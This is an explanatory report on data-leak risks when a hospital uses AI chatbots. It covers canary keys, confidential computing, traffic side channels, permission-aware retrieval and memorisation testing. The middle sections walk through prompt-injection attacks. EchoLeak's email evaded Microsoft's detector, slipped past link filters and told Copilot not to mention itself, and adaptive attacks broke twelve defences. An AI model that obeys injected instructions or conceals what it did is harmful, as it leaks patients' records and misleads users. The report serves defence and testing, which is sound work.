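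Keys make better bait than links, since a scanner may open a link automatically but has no legitimate reason to log in with a key. Thieves also tend to use keys quickly. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) reports that six machines stole 53 planted AWS keys from decoy servers over six days and tried to use each one on Amazon's cheapest AI model within ten seconds. But some readers are slower, as the link in the Feishu chat shows. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that some links were first used months after the request, so the hospital should leave the accounts open for at least that long.

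The more canaries are planted, the stronger the evidence against leaks when none of them triggers an alarm. If a fraction *p* of prompts leak to someone who then uses the secret, the chance of at least one alarm from *n* independent canaries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Prompts leaked and secret used | Chance of an alarm from 1,000 canaries | From 3,000 canaries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 63% | 95% |
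| 1% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |

If 3,000 canaries raise no alarm, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%, or one prompt in a thousand. But this rate counts only leaks in which the finder uses the secret. If only one finder in a hundred would use it, as many as 10% of prompts could be leaking. An employee who reads logs out of curiosity, or a company that collects them for training, would never set off the alarm.

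The formula also assumes that leaks occur independently, but the October thefts came in bursts. Suppose an intruder copies everything for two hours in a month and tries every key. If the hospital spreads 3,000 canaries evenly over the month, about eight will fall within those two hours and the alarm will go off. If it sends all 3,000 in one afternoon, it will almost certainly miss the intruder and wrongly conclude that the service is safe.

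To test a privacy setting, the hospital can send half of the canaries with ZDR on and half with it off. If 20 of 1,500 raise an alarm without the setting and none with it, the setting makes a difference. If the numbers are 20 and 18, it probably doesn't. If a route involves several companies, an alarm won't show which one leaked, so the hospital would have to change one company at a time to find out.

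Dragos also recommends filters that remove passwords and keys from prompts before they leave the organization. These work for secrets in a known format, but they would let through a letter about a patient's HIV test because nothing in it looks like a password or key.

### Running the model in-house

A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers doesn't send its prompts through a router, reseller or hosting provider. The software is free, and the cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list costs $6,950, but Dragos thinks that for most teams, running their own model makes sense only for their most sensitive work.

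The hospital then has to do the hosting provider's security work itself. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 AI endpoints exposed on the open internet, only 2% of which had a login gate. A scan from outside can't count the systems behind a firewall, so the figure doesn't show how common it is to leave a system exposed. But the mistake is easy to make, because many of these programs don't ask for a password unless the owner turns that on, as *We Scanned 1 Million Exposed AI Services* (The Hacker News, 2026) explains in its account of a scan by the security company Intruder. Intruder found a user's full chat history open to anyone, and more than 90 exposed systems for building chatbots and agents, some of them in government and finance.

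Attackers look for such systems too. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports that two flaws together let an outsider run commands on a self-hosted gateway without logging in, and that researchers have linked their use to a ransomware group. An in-house model with access to email or the web can also leak data through prompt injection, in which it follows instructions hidden in a document. Running the model in-house therefore means trusting the hospital's own IT department instead of several suppliers, which may or may not be safer.

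### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to let a hospital use someone else's computer without trusting its owner. Normally, a server's administrator can read whatever is in its memory. In a confidential system, the processor sets aside an area of memory and blocks the rest of the machine, including the administrator's software, from reading it. Many designs also encrypt that area, so the data is unencrypted only inside the processor.

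The customer still needs to know that the computer at the other end really works this way. Remote attestation is meant to prove it. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which Apple described in 2024 and uses for requests that are too large for an iPhone, goes through these steps:

1. Apple publishes the software that its servers run and enters a fingerprint of each version in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed.
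2. When a server starts, its security hardware takes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. It signs this fingerprint, along with the server's public encryption key, using a secret key that belongs to that hardware.
3. The iPhone checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint in the public log. If either check fails, it sends nothing.
4. The iPhone encrypts the request so that only servers that passed can read it. The machines that carry the request across Apple's network can't.
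5. The server decrypts the request, answers it and deletes it. It also discards the keys to its own storage whenever it restarts.

This is much better evidence than a ZDR policy, because outside researchers can examine the published software and see whether it keeps logs. It would also have prevented an intruder who copied requests as they reached a provider's systems from reading them, since they would still have been encrypted. But attestation doesn't show that the approved software is free of flaws, and Apple's customers still have to trust Apple, which made the chips and vouches for their keys. If a hospital reaches a confidential server through an ordinary router, its prompts are less protected because the router reads them first.

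The greatest weakness is physical access. In 2025, three research teams attacked the protections in Intel and AMD server processors by placing a small device between the processor and its memory. The encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text, so someone watching the traffic can learn to recognise values. One attack, Battering RAM, used a device that cost about $50. The other two, WireTap and TEE.fail, needed less than $1,000 of equipment and recovered secret keys used for attestation. An attacker with such a key can falsely certify that a server is isolated, and the server will pass the customer's check in step 3. TEE.fail worked on the newer generation of memory and also undermined the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips.

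Intel and AMD regard attacks of this kind as outside their threat model. That exclusion matters a great deal to the hospital because a hosting provider's staff can open the servers. The researchers did not demonstrate these attacks on Apple's servers, which use Apple's own chips. Confidential computing therefore protects well against remote intruders and administrators who have only software access, but less reliably against a dishonest provider who can physically tamper with the hardware.

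### What encrypted traffic gives away

Someone who can watch the hospital's encrypted connection but not decrypt it, such as its internet provider, may learn what a doctor is asking about. Chatbots usually send an answer a few words at a time. Encryption hides the words but not the size of each packet or the time between packets, and answers on different subjects produce different patterns of size and timing.

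McDonald and Bar Or (2025), two Microsoft researchers, measured this leak in *Whisper Leak*. They asked 28 models variously worded questions about the legality of money laundering, mixed with unrelated questions, and trained a program to tell the two kinds apart from the sizes and timings alone. They estimated that, for many of the models, the program could find 5–20% of the money laundering conversations with no false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was about that subject. An eavesdropper would miss most of the people asking about it but could be nearly certain about those it identified.

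This result shows that the program could recognise a chosen topic under test conditions, not that it could read a conversation. But revealing the topic is often enough to do harm, for instance if it shows that someone is asking about an abortion. OpenAI, Microsoft and other suppliers responded by adding random amounts of filler to their answers. McDonald and Bar Or found that adding filler, sending words in larger batches and inserting dummy packets all reduced the leak, but none removed it. A hospital can avoid the leak by asking for the whole answer at once, though doctors would wait longer for the first word.

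Timing can also reveal what other customers have sent. If a provider has recently processed a long passage and kept the result in memory, it answers faster when the same passage arrives again. A stranger could guess the opening of someone's prompt and confirm the guess from the speed of the reply. Providers can prevent this by keeping each customer's cached text separate, but many of a router's customers may look like a single one to the provider. *CacheProbe* audits OpenRouter for this weakness.

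### Computing on encrypted data

Fully homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the server. The hospital encrypts its prompt and keeps the key. The provider does arithmetic directly on the encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted answer that only the hospital can decrypt. For example, adding an encrypted 3 to an encrypted 5 gives an encrypted 8. The provider never sees the prompt, so an intruder, a curious employee or a device on the memory wires would get only scrambled numbers. The security depends on mathematical problems with no known efficient solution.

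Computing on encrypted data is slow. Each operation adds a little random noise to the encrypted numbers, and the server has to reduce it repeatedly before it ruins the result. A language model also relies on steps such as finding the largest of several numbers, which are easy for a processor but awkward to express as addition and multiplication. *THOR* (2024), a system for running language models on encrypted text, needed about ten minutes on one data-centre graphics chip to process 128 tokens with BERT-base. BERT-base, a 2018 model with 110 million weights, processes the same text unencrypted in a fraction of a second. The models behind current chatbots are hundreds or thousands of times larger and have to repeat much of the work for every token they write. A hospital could perhaps use the method to sort short messages overnight, but it is too slow to answer a doctor who is waiting.

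## Assistants that read private documents and act

A hospital's chatbot may put the wrong patient's record in a prompt, or find the right record but email it to a stranger, even if no outsider can read the prompts. Either can happen with records that the model never trained on.

### Searches that ignore permissions

The software that builds the chatbot's index needs an account that can open every record in it, including records that a nurse's account can't open. The system therefore has to apply the nurse's permissions to each search, and how safe the records are depends on where it does this.

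Suppose the index holds 200,000 passages and a nurse on the orthopaedic ward is allowed to see 600 of them. The nurse asks the chatbot about a neighbour who is a psychiatric patient at the same hospital.

- **Access checked before retrieval.** The software looks up the nurse's permissions and searches only the 600 passages. The neighbour's letters never enter the prompt, so no question can draw them out.
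- **Access left to the model.** The software searches all 200,000 passages, pastes in the five closest, which come from the neighbour's letters, and tells the model not to reveal anything the nurse may not see. The model will probably refuse at first. But the nurse can rephrase the question as often as they like, and the letters will be in the prompt every time.

Some systems search everything, then remove the passages the user is not allowed to see before the model receives them. This keeps the text out of the prompt but can still reveal that it exists. If most questions return five passages and a nurse's question about a neighbour and HIV returns none, the nurse may guess that the system found passages and removed them.

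Checking permissions before retrieval works only if they are current. If the index copies them only at midnight, a nurse who changes wards at noon can still search the old ward's records until then. The index also needs as much protection as the records, since an attacker can sometimes recover text from embeddings. In *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 152 papers on such systems and found that researchers have concentrated more on attacks than on defences.

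A programming error can cause an assistant to ignore even a correct rule. Computing's *Microsoft Copilot bug led to confidential emails being summarised* reports that in January 2026, Microsoft's assistant began summarising emails marked "Confidential" although customers had set rules against this. The emails were in users' own Drafts and Sent Items folders, so the bug did not show people each other's mail.

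A hospital can test a chatbot's permission checks by planting an invented patient's record where only psychiatrists may see it, then logging in as a nurse and asking about it. The tester should check both the chatbot's answer and the passages the software put in the prompt. If the record was in the prompt, the permission check failed, even if the answer revealed nothing from it.

### Why a model can't tell instructions from data

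Permission checks don't stop prompt injection. For example, a stranger emails a hospital a fake administrative notice. When a doctor asks the hospital's chatbot to summarise the morning's mail, it follows instructions in the notice to look up a patient and send the record to an outside address. The doctor was entitled to see that record, so every permission check passed.

In older software, an attacker can similarly type a database command into a box meant for a name. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the name separately, so that the database never runs the name as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data, so it receives the hospital's standing instructions, the doctor's question and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens. Developers can put markers around the email, but these are tokens too, and the model has only learned from examples how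 to treat the text between them. The email also has to influence the model's output for the model to summarise it.

Filtering out everything that looks like an instruction wouldn't work either, because ordinary letters are full of instructions. A consultant may write "please repeat the blood test in two weeks", and the doctor wants to see that in the summary. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) similarly notes that software can't check free text against a strict format the way it can check a database entry.

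Willison (2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. The hospital's chatbot has all three, since it can search patient records, read outside email and send messages.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send an organisation's private data to an outside attacker. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mailboxes, files, internal websites and Teams chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains that the attack could expose everything in Copilot's prompt, including the documents it had just retrieved and the whole conversation so far. The attacker didn't need an account, and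 the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. The employee only had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email.

The team had to get past several obstacles:

1. Copilot reads an email only if its search selects it. The team wrote a long email with sections on many everyday office subjects, so that some part of it would match many different questions.
2. Microsoft used a detector to catch injections. The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, and the detector let it through.
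3. The data needed a way out. The email's instructions led Copilot to pick the most sensitive information in its prompt and write it into a web address on the attacker's server.
4. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them. The employee would still have had to click the link, so the team made Copilot present the address as an image, which a browser loads automatically.
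5. Microsoft allowed the browser to load images only from approved sites. One of these, a Teams service, would fetch any address it was given, and so it passed the data on.

The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

Aim Labs reported the flaw privately. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft began repairs by April and finished them in May, on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. Microsoft published the flaw on 11 June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the public catalogue of software flaws. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*.

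Microsoft said that EchoLeak affected no customers, and Aim Labs knew of none, though outsiders can't check this without Microsoft's logs. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit and say that someone had "weaponized" it, but only researchers are known to have run it. The demonstration shows that the leak was possible, but Ravia doesn't say how often Copilot retrieved the email or followed its instructions, so it's unclear how reliably a criminal could have caused the leak.

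*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw from February 2024 in which an email made the assistant search the victim's inbox and hide the results in a link. The victim had to click the link for the attack to work. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

### ReLeak and other cases from 2026

The same research team, now part of Cato Networks, published three new zero-click attacks on Copilot, called ReLeak, on 3 December 2026. The team used AI agents to write and test the malicious emails, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft's injection detector again failed to stop the attacks. Copilot refused a direct order but followed one that looked like a business requirement, according to *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

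Each attack sent the data out in a different way. One used an image address that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, fetched. In another, Copilot created a document containing a web address, which Microsoft's background software opened even after the conversation had ended. The third made Copilot run code that contacted the attacker's server directly from an area that Microsoft's documentation described as cut off from the outside network.

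According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, the team reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft fixed them between 17 September and 15 November. At least one flaw therefore stayed open for more than 12 weeks after Microsoft learned of it. Cato, which sells security products, knows of no affected customers but says Microsoft has made "too little progress" since EchoLeak. The evidence at least partly supports this criticism. Microsoft had blocked the routes EchoLeak used to get data out, but other routes remained, and Copilot could still mistake an email for a legitimate request.

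Researchers found other leaks in the same year. The Next Web describes SearchLeak, a Copilot flaw disclosed in June that could expose emails and calendar entries after one click, and TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* describes another, CoSnitch, in August. In a demonstration, Check Point researchers also made ChatGPT pass a user's email from a connected Gmail account to another ChatGPT account, according to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*. OpenAI has closed that route. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing injection tools aimed at AI agents.

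### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Developers have tried to protect these assistants by telling the model to ignore instructions in documents, training it to resist them, and putting a detector in front of it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers used automated attacks that generate a text, try it on the defended system, score the result and revise the text accordingly. They also ran a contest in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences by hand.

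| Defence | How it works | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to concentrate on it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector looks for attacks | Above 90% |
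| PIGuard | A separate detector looks for attacks | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request and checks whether the assistant takes the same actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two defences based on instructions and 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign.

The detectors failed partly because many successful injections looked like ordinary office rules, such as a requirement to delete a temporary file after moving a meeting. A detector strict enough to catch them would also block many genuine messages. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

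The results have limits. Two of the twelve defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly guard against jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its own rules. The researchers used different tests for different defences, so the table doesn't show which is best. They also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and their attack on the detectors used each detector's confidence score. A stranger who emails a hospital wouldn't see that score, though they might be able to buy the same product and practise on it.

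Testing with automated attacks alone cannot show that a defence is secure. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded in every scenario.

### Newer models

Models have become harder to attack, but the measured improvement depends heavily on the attacker. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from 2025. An attack usually counted as successful only if it made the assistant do something harmful without revealing this in its final answer. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

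Contestants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues regard the rates as an upper bound for attacks of this type. But the rates are averages over people whose skill varied widely, and an expert could succeed more often. The organisers have repeated the contest with newer models, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

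In September 2026, *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues) tested more recent models using a small AI model trained to write injections. Two earlier automated methods had failed every time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra. The new attacker succeeded on 18.3% of single attempts, and within ten attempts in 45.0% of test cases. It also succeeded within ten attempts in 47.3% of cases against GPT-6-Luna, which it had never trained against.

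### What a 1% success rate means

Suppose an injection works on the hospital's chatbot 1% of the time, and an attacker sends 500 messages over a year, or about ten a week. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so the attacker has about a 99.3% chance of at least one success. If the chatbot retrieves only one message in ten, the attacker gets 50 attempts and still has a 39% chance of success.

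Attempts are not usually independent, though. In Yin and colleagues' test, the success rate was 18.3% per attempt. If the attempts had been independent, ten of them would have produced at least one success in 87% of cases, but the actual figure was 45%. Some cases were easy to break, while in others every attempt failed. At the extreme, an injection might always work on 1% of hospitals and never on the rest, so sending it 500 times to the same hospital would be no more effective than sending it once.

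But an attacker can reword the message or send it to 500 hospitals. At a 1% success rate, 500 messages would produce five successes on average. In the public contest, successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, and contestants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked. A success rate that would be excellent for a spam filter to allow can therefore be unacceptable for an assistant that can send out patient records.

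### Limiting what the assistant can do

A safer approach is to assume that some injections will succeed and limit the damage. The simplest way is to remove one part of Willison's trifecta. The hospital could use one chatbot to search patient records and another to read outside email. If neither has the other's access or can pass text to the other, instructions in a stranger's email can't reach the chatbot that opens the records.

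Blocking every route by which data can leave is harder, as the Copilot cases show. Microsoft had a list of approved sites, but one of them forwarded data elsewhere. Restricting the network connection isn't enough for a chatbot that is allowed to send email, because a prompt injection can make it put a record in a normal-looking message, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out.

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, controls each action separately. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, describes how it divides the work between two language models and an ordinary program called an interpreter. Suppose a doctor asks the chatbot to send a patient's latest test result to the patient's GP:

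1. The planning model sees the doctor's request but none of the documents. It writes a short program: find the latest result, find the GP's address, and send one to the other.
2. The interpreter runs the program and searches the records.
3. A second model, which can't use any tools, reads the documents and extracts the result and the address. If a document contains an injection, this is the only model that reads it.
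4. The interpreter stores each extracted item with a label saying where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before the email goes out, the interpreter checks these labels against rules that the hospital has written. It might allow a test result to go to an address from the hospital's own directory of GPs, but not to an address from an incoming email.

If the software works as designed, a document can't add a step to the plan or choose a different tool. This protection doesn't depend on either model recognising an attack, so rewording an order to send the record elsewhere doesn't help an attacker. The twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke gave no such guarantee.

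CaMeL doesn't guarantee that the extracted information is true. A malicious letter could still make the second model return the wrong dose, and the interpreter would pass it on. The design also treats the doctor's request as trusted, so it offers less protection if the doctor pastes a stranger's text into the request. Protection also depends on the hospital's rules. If they allow results to go to any address in a patient's file, an attacker who can change the file can redirect the results.

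The checks apply when the program uses a tool, but EchoLeak's data left when a browser displayed an answer. The hospital would therefore have to treat displaying an answer as a way of sending data, or show answers as plain text without links or images. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that the plans use a restricted form of the programming language Python, and that some of its features make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow.

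The design also rules out some tasks, such as "read the GP's email and do what it asks", because the planning model has to write the plan before any documents are read. Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a standard set of assistant tasks, and it completed 77% of them, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The drop at a hospital could be larger or smaller, depending on how much of the work involves following instructions in letters.

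The hospital could let staff approve actions that the rules would otherwise block. But people tend to accept what an AI proposes, as Bono found with security analysts, and an assistant following injected instructions may misdescribe its action. Ordinary software should therefore produce the approval screen and show the actual recipient and the full text of the message, not the assistant's summary.

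## Testing whether a model has memorised its training data

A model can learn to predict most of a hospital letter from what letters have in common. For example, "patient" is a good guess after "Thank you for referring this" in any letter. But nothing in the other letters predicts one patient's phone number, so the model can only get better at predicting that number by storing it.

Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues tested this explanation in *TRAP* (2026), using invented job applications. They fine-tuned small language models to produce a "portal number" for each applicant. A rule that the text never stated determined the number from six details in the application. When the rule was easy, the models learned it within a few passes through the data and memorised almost nothing. When the rule was too hard to learn, they linked each number to the applicant's name and ID instead.

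### Repetition, size and rarity

In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that prompts alone could make GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, output passages of its training data, including people's contact details. They counted a text as extractable if some prompt made it the model's most likely output. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) explain in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* that this definition had an obvious flaw, because a model told to "repeat the following sentence" can output anything. Carlini's team therefore used only short prompts, but still got many false positives, such as the numbers from 1 to 100 or "I love you" repeated many times. To remove these, they compared GPT-2 with a smaller model or a compression program and kept only text to which GPT-2 gave an unexpectedly high probability.

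A scaling study found that memorisation increases with model size, the number of times a passage appears in the training data, and prompt length. According to *FictionalQA* (2025), the effect of repetition is the most widely confirmed result in this field, and larger models need fewer repetitions to memorise a passage. Removing duplicates from the training data reduces memorisation and often improves the model.

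Model size affects memorisation less regularly than repetition does. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) found that the memorisation rate rises steadily each time a model's size is multiplied, but differs greatly between model families and isn't always higher in more capable models. In Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, size had no consistent effect as long as training stopped at the right time. A hospital therefore can't assume that a small model is safe.

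A detail can be repeated often and still be rare. A patient's unusual diagnosis may appear in 20 letters about that patient and in nobody else's, so the model sees it often but can't work it out from letters about other patients. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues added a few examples asking for an applicant's "favourite number" to a large set of ordinary ones. The numbers were random, so a model could only learn them by memorising them. Such rare, unpredictable details were especially prone to memorisation.

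Developers usually stop training when a model's predictions on separate text stop improving. This limits memorisation, which in the same experiments kept rising until training had lasted about ten times as long. But the stopping point depends on average performance, which barely reflects a few unusual patients. Memorisation also starts before that point. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a medical model on the Yale records, memorisation rose substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, while predictions and diagnoses kept improving until the seventh. The share of outputs that repeated 30 tokens from a record was 7.53% at the seventh pass and 11.61% at the tenth.

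### The standard test

The usual test, discoverable extraction, starts with a passage the tester knows was in the training data. The tester gives the model the first 50 tokens (about 37 English words), lets it write the next 50 and checks whether they match the original exactly. The model always picks the most probable next token, so the test gives a single yes or no for each passage.

Chatbots usually pick at random from several likely tokens, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore proposed measuring the probability that the model produces the right continuation. The tester doesn't have to run the prompt thousands of times. A single pass through the passage gives the model's probability for each correct token, and multiplying them gives the probability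 of the whole continuation:

*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

If the model gives each of the 50 correct tokens a probability of 91.2%, the whole continuation has a probability of about 1%. If *p* is the chance that it appears in one try, the chance that it appears at least once in *n* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the same formula as for canaries. With a 1% chance per try, 100 tries give a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker who wants a 95% chance needs about 300 tries.

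The yes-or-no test would have marked this passage as extractable, because the correct token is the most probable one at every step. The test can also make the opposite error. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. When Llama 1 13B, an early open model from Meta, was prompted with a passage from the novel, its most probable tokens led to a slightly different sentence, so the standard test found no extraction. But the exact text had a probability of 14.31%, so the model would produce it about one time in seven.

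Both versions assume that the attacker already has the start of the passage. This is quite realistic for hospital letters, many of which open with a standard heading, a name and a date of birth. Chen and Shokri, in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, suggest that an attacker might also have a partly leaked document, or one with the personal details blacked out. The probabilistic version also needs the model's token probabilities. A hospital that runs its own model can read these directly, but customers of a closed model may need the supplier to run the test for them.

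### Comparing training text with similar text

A model that assigns a high probability to a passage hasn't necessarily memorised it, because the passage may be easy to predict or the prompt may give it away. Cooper and colleagues show this with a deliberately flawed test, in which they asked a version of OLMo 2, an open model whose training data is public, to repeat Wikipedia passages word for word. It repeated 70.1% of passages from its training data and 70.6% of passages written too late to be included. Someone who tested only the first group might have wrongly reported that the model leaks 70% of its training data.

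Using the same minimum score for all texts can misjudge what a model has memorised, because some texts are easier to predict than others. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) compared a very unpredictable language with a more predictable one. A fixed minimum score classed none of the training text in the first language as memorised and nearly all of it in the second. Measures that accounted for predictability showed that the model had memorised nearly all of the first and only part of the second.

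Cooper and colleagues instead set the cut-off by testing controls, which are similar passages that the model has never seen. Their matched comparison has five steps:

1. Fix the whole method in advance, including the model, the length of the prompt and the way of scoring. The score can be the probability of the exact continuation.
2. Choose a false-positive rate, α.
3. Collect *N* controls from the same kind of source as the passage under test, with the same format and length. None of them, and no near-copy of them, may have been in the training data.
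4. Score the passage and the controls in exactly the same way.
5. Calculate the p-value, and claim memorisation only if it is no greater than α:

p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the passage) ÷ (*N* + 1)

The rule is equivalent to a score threshold. The passage must score strictly higher than the control with the *K*th-highest score, where *K* is α(*N* + 1) rounded down to a whole number.

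Suppose the hospital has 999 controls and accepts a false-positive rate of 1%. *K* is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so a letter has to score higher than the tenth-highest control. If nine controls score at least as high as the letter, its p-value is 10 ÷ 1,000, or 1%, and the hospital can say that the model has memorised it. A tenth such control would raise the p-value to 1.1%, which is too high for the hospital to say so.

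The rule works because a letter the model had never seen would score like one more control, equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It would therefore have a 10-in-1,000 chance of landing in the top ten. This calculation requires no assumption about how language models work. A prompt that makes all text easier to reproduce, such as "repeat after me", raises the controls' scores too, so the threshold rises with them.

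The number of controls limits how strict the test can be. If the letter must beat every control, the false-positive rate is 0.1% with 999 controls and 1% with 99, and it cannot be set any lower. The rate is also an average over all the sets of controls the hospital could have drawn. With 999 controls and a nominal rate of 1%, the true rate would lie between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of those sets. The rate applies to each letter separately, so if the hospital tests 1,000 letters at a 1% rate, about ten could pass just because they are predictable.

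### Results for Wikipedia and for books

Cooper and colleagues ran the comparison on OLMo 2 32B, the largest model in its family. They used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after that data ended. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and tested continuations of two lengths.

| | 10-token continuation | 50-token continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages reproduced exactly | 7.54% | 0.74% |
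| False-positive floor, from the controls | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability needed to claim memorisation, at a false-positive rate of 0.1% | 95% | 0.0009% |
| Training passages shown to be memorised, after subtracting false positives | 1.06% | 2.64% |

The first two rows come from the yes-or-no test. At 10 tokens, the floor is about 24% of the rate for training passages, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions are not evidence of memorisation. The comparison can't show which ones. All of these passages were in the training data, but the model would probably have completed some of them correctly without having seen them.

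The lower two rows use the probability the model gives each continuation. The 50-token test revealed more memorisation than the 10-token test, even though the model reproduced far fewer of the longer continuations. A model almost never gives an unseen 50-token passage a noticeable probability, so even 1 in 100,000 suggests memorisation. A 10-token continuation has to be almost certain before it suggests the same.

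This problem affects research on attacks as well as suppliers' claims. Cooper and colleagues criticise several studies that count short matches as extraction without testing controls, including a 2026 study of copyrighted books that counts runs of just five words. They also reject the opposite argument, that extraction proves nothing because models can complete text they never trained on. The studies behind that argument didn't remove near-copies of training text from the material they treated as unseen.

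Such near-copies are easy to miss, and leaving them among the controls makes a model look safer than it is. Twelve of the 5,000 Wikipedia controls turned out to contain text from before the cut-off date. Removing those twelve raised the share of passages shown to be memorised from 0.44% to 3.06% under the strictest setting, in which a passage has to beat every control.

For books, the team tested Llama 3.1 70B, a later Meta model, by comparing a book it had trained on with a newer book by the same author. The team removed quotations from older works, such as those from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in *Sunrise on the Reaping*, then used the newer book's highest-scoring passage to set the threshold. The thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. By this measure, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and almost none of *Killer Instinct*, a thriller by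 Joseph Finder. This version of the test has no guaranteed false-positive rate, because it relies on the highest score from one book instead of a random sample of controls.

In practice, most of that memorised text would never appear in a model's output. To have a 95% chance of producing a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹, an attacker would need about 3 × 10²¹ tries. At 1,000 tries a second, this would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With 100,000 tries for each passage, an attacker could expect to extract 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling text "extractably memorised" only if it passes the matched comparison and an attacker could extract it in a realistic number of tries.

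Attackers can also extract text with a systematic search instead of random tries. One such search took about as much computation as 20 random tries, returned 800 candidate continuations for each prompt, and recovered some passages that random sampling would probably not have produced in 100,000 tries. An attacker would still have to recognise the right continuation among the 800, but a supplier who relies on a low probability of extraction per try should say which extraction methods it considered.

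### What an exact match misses

If a model writes "admitted on 3 March with chest pain" where the letter has "admitted 3 March with chest pain", an exact test finds no leak, but the patient's privacy is no better protected. In the *Gatsby* example, three slightly different versions of the passage had a combined probability of about 36%, compared with 14% for the exact text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia passages, counting a passage as extractable if its probability was at least 0.1%. They found that 1.42% of passages were extractable when they required an exact match, and 2.57% when they allowed small differences.

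Chen and Shokri study continuations that a model gets partly right, counting the tokens in the true continuation that were not the model's top prediction. In their example, a model completes "Alice's ID is 123 456" with 666 instead of 789. A test that requires an exact match would count this as safe, but if an attacker changes the first 6 to a 7, the model produces the 8 and the 9. Their attack corrects such errors by comparing the model's probabilities with those of a second model, and it recovered some continuations in which one or two of ten tokens had been wrong.

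They conclude that about 90% of training data is partly memorised in a way that exact tests miss. That figure is hard to read as a measure of leakage, because a good model also correctly predicts many tokens in text it has never seen. Counting correct tokens therefore requires matched controls, just as exact-match tests do.

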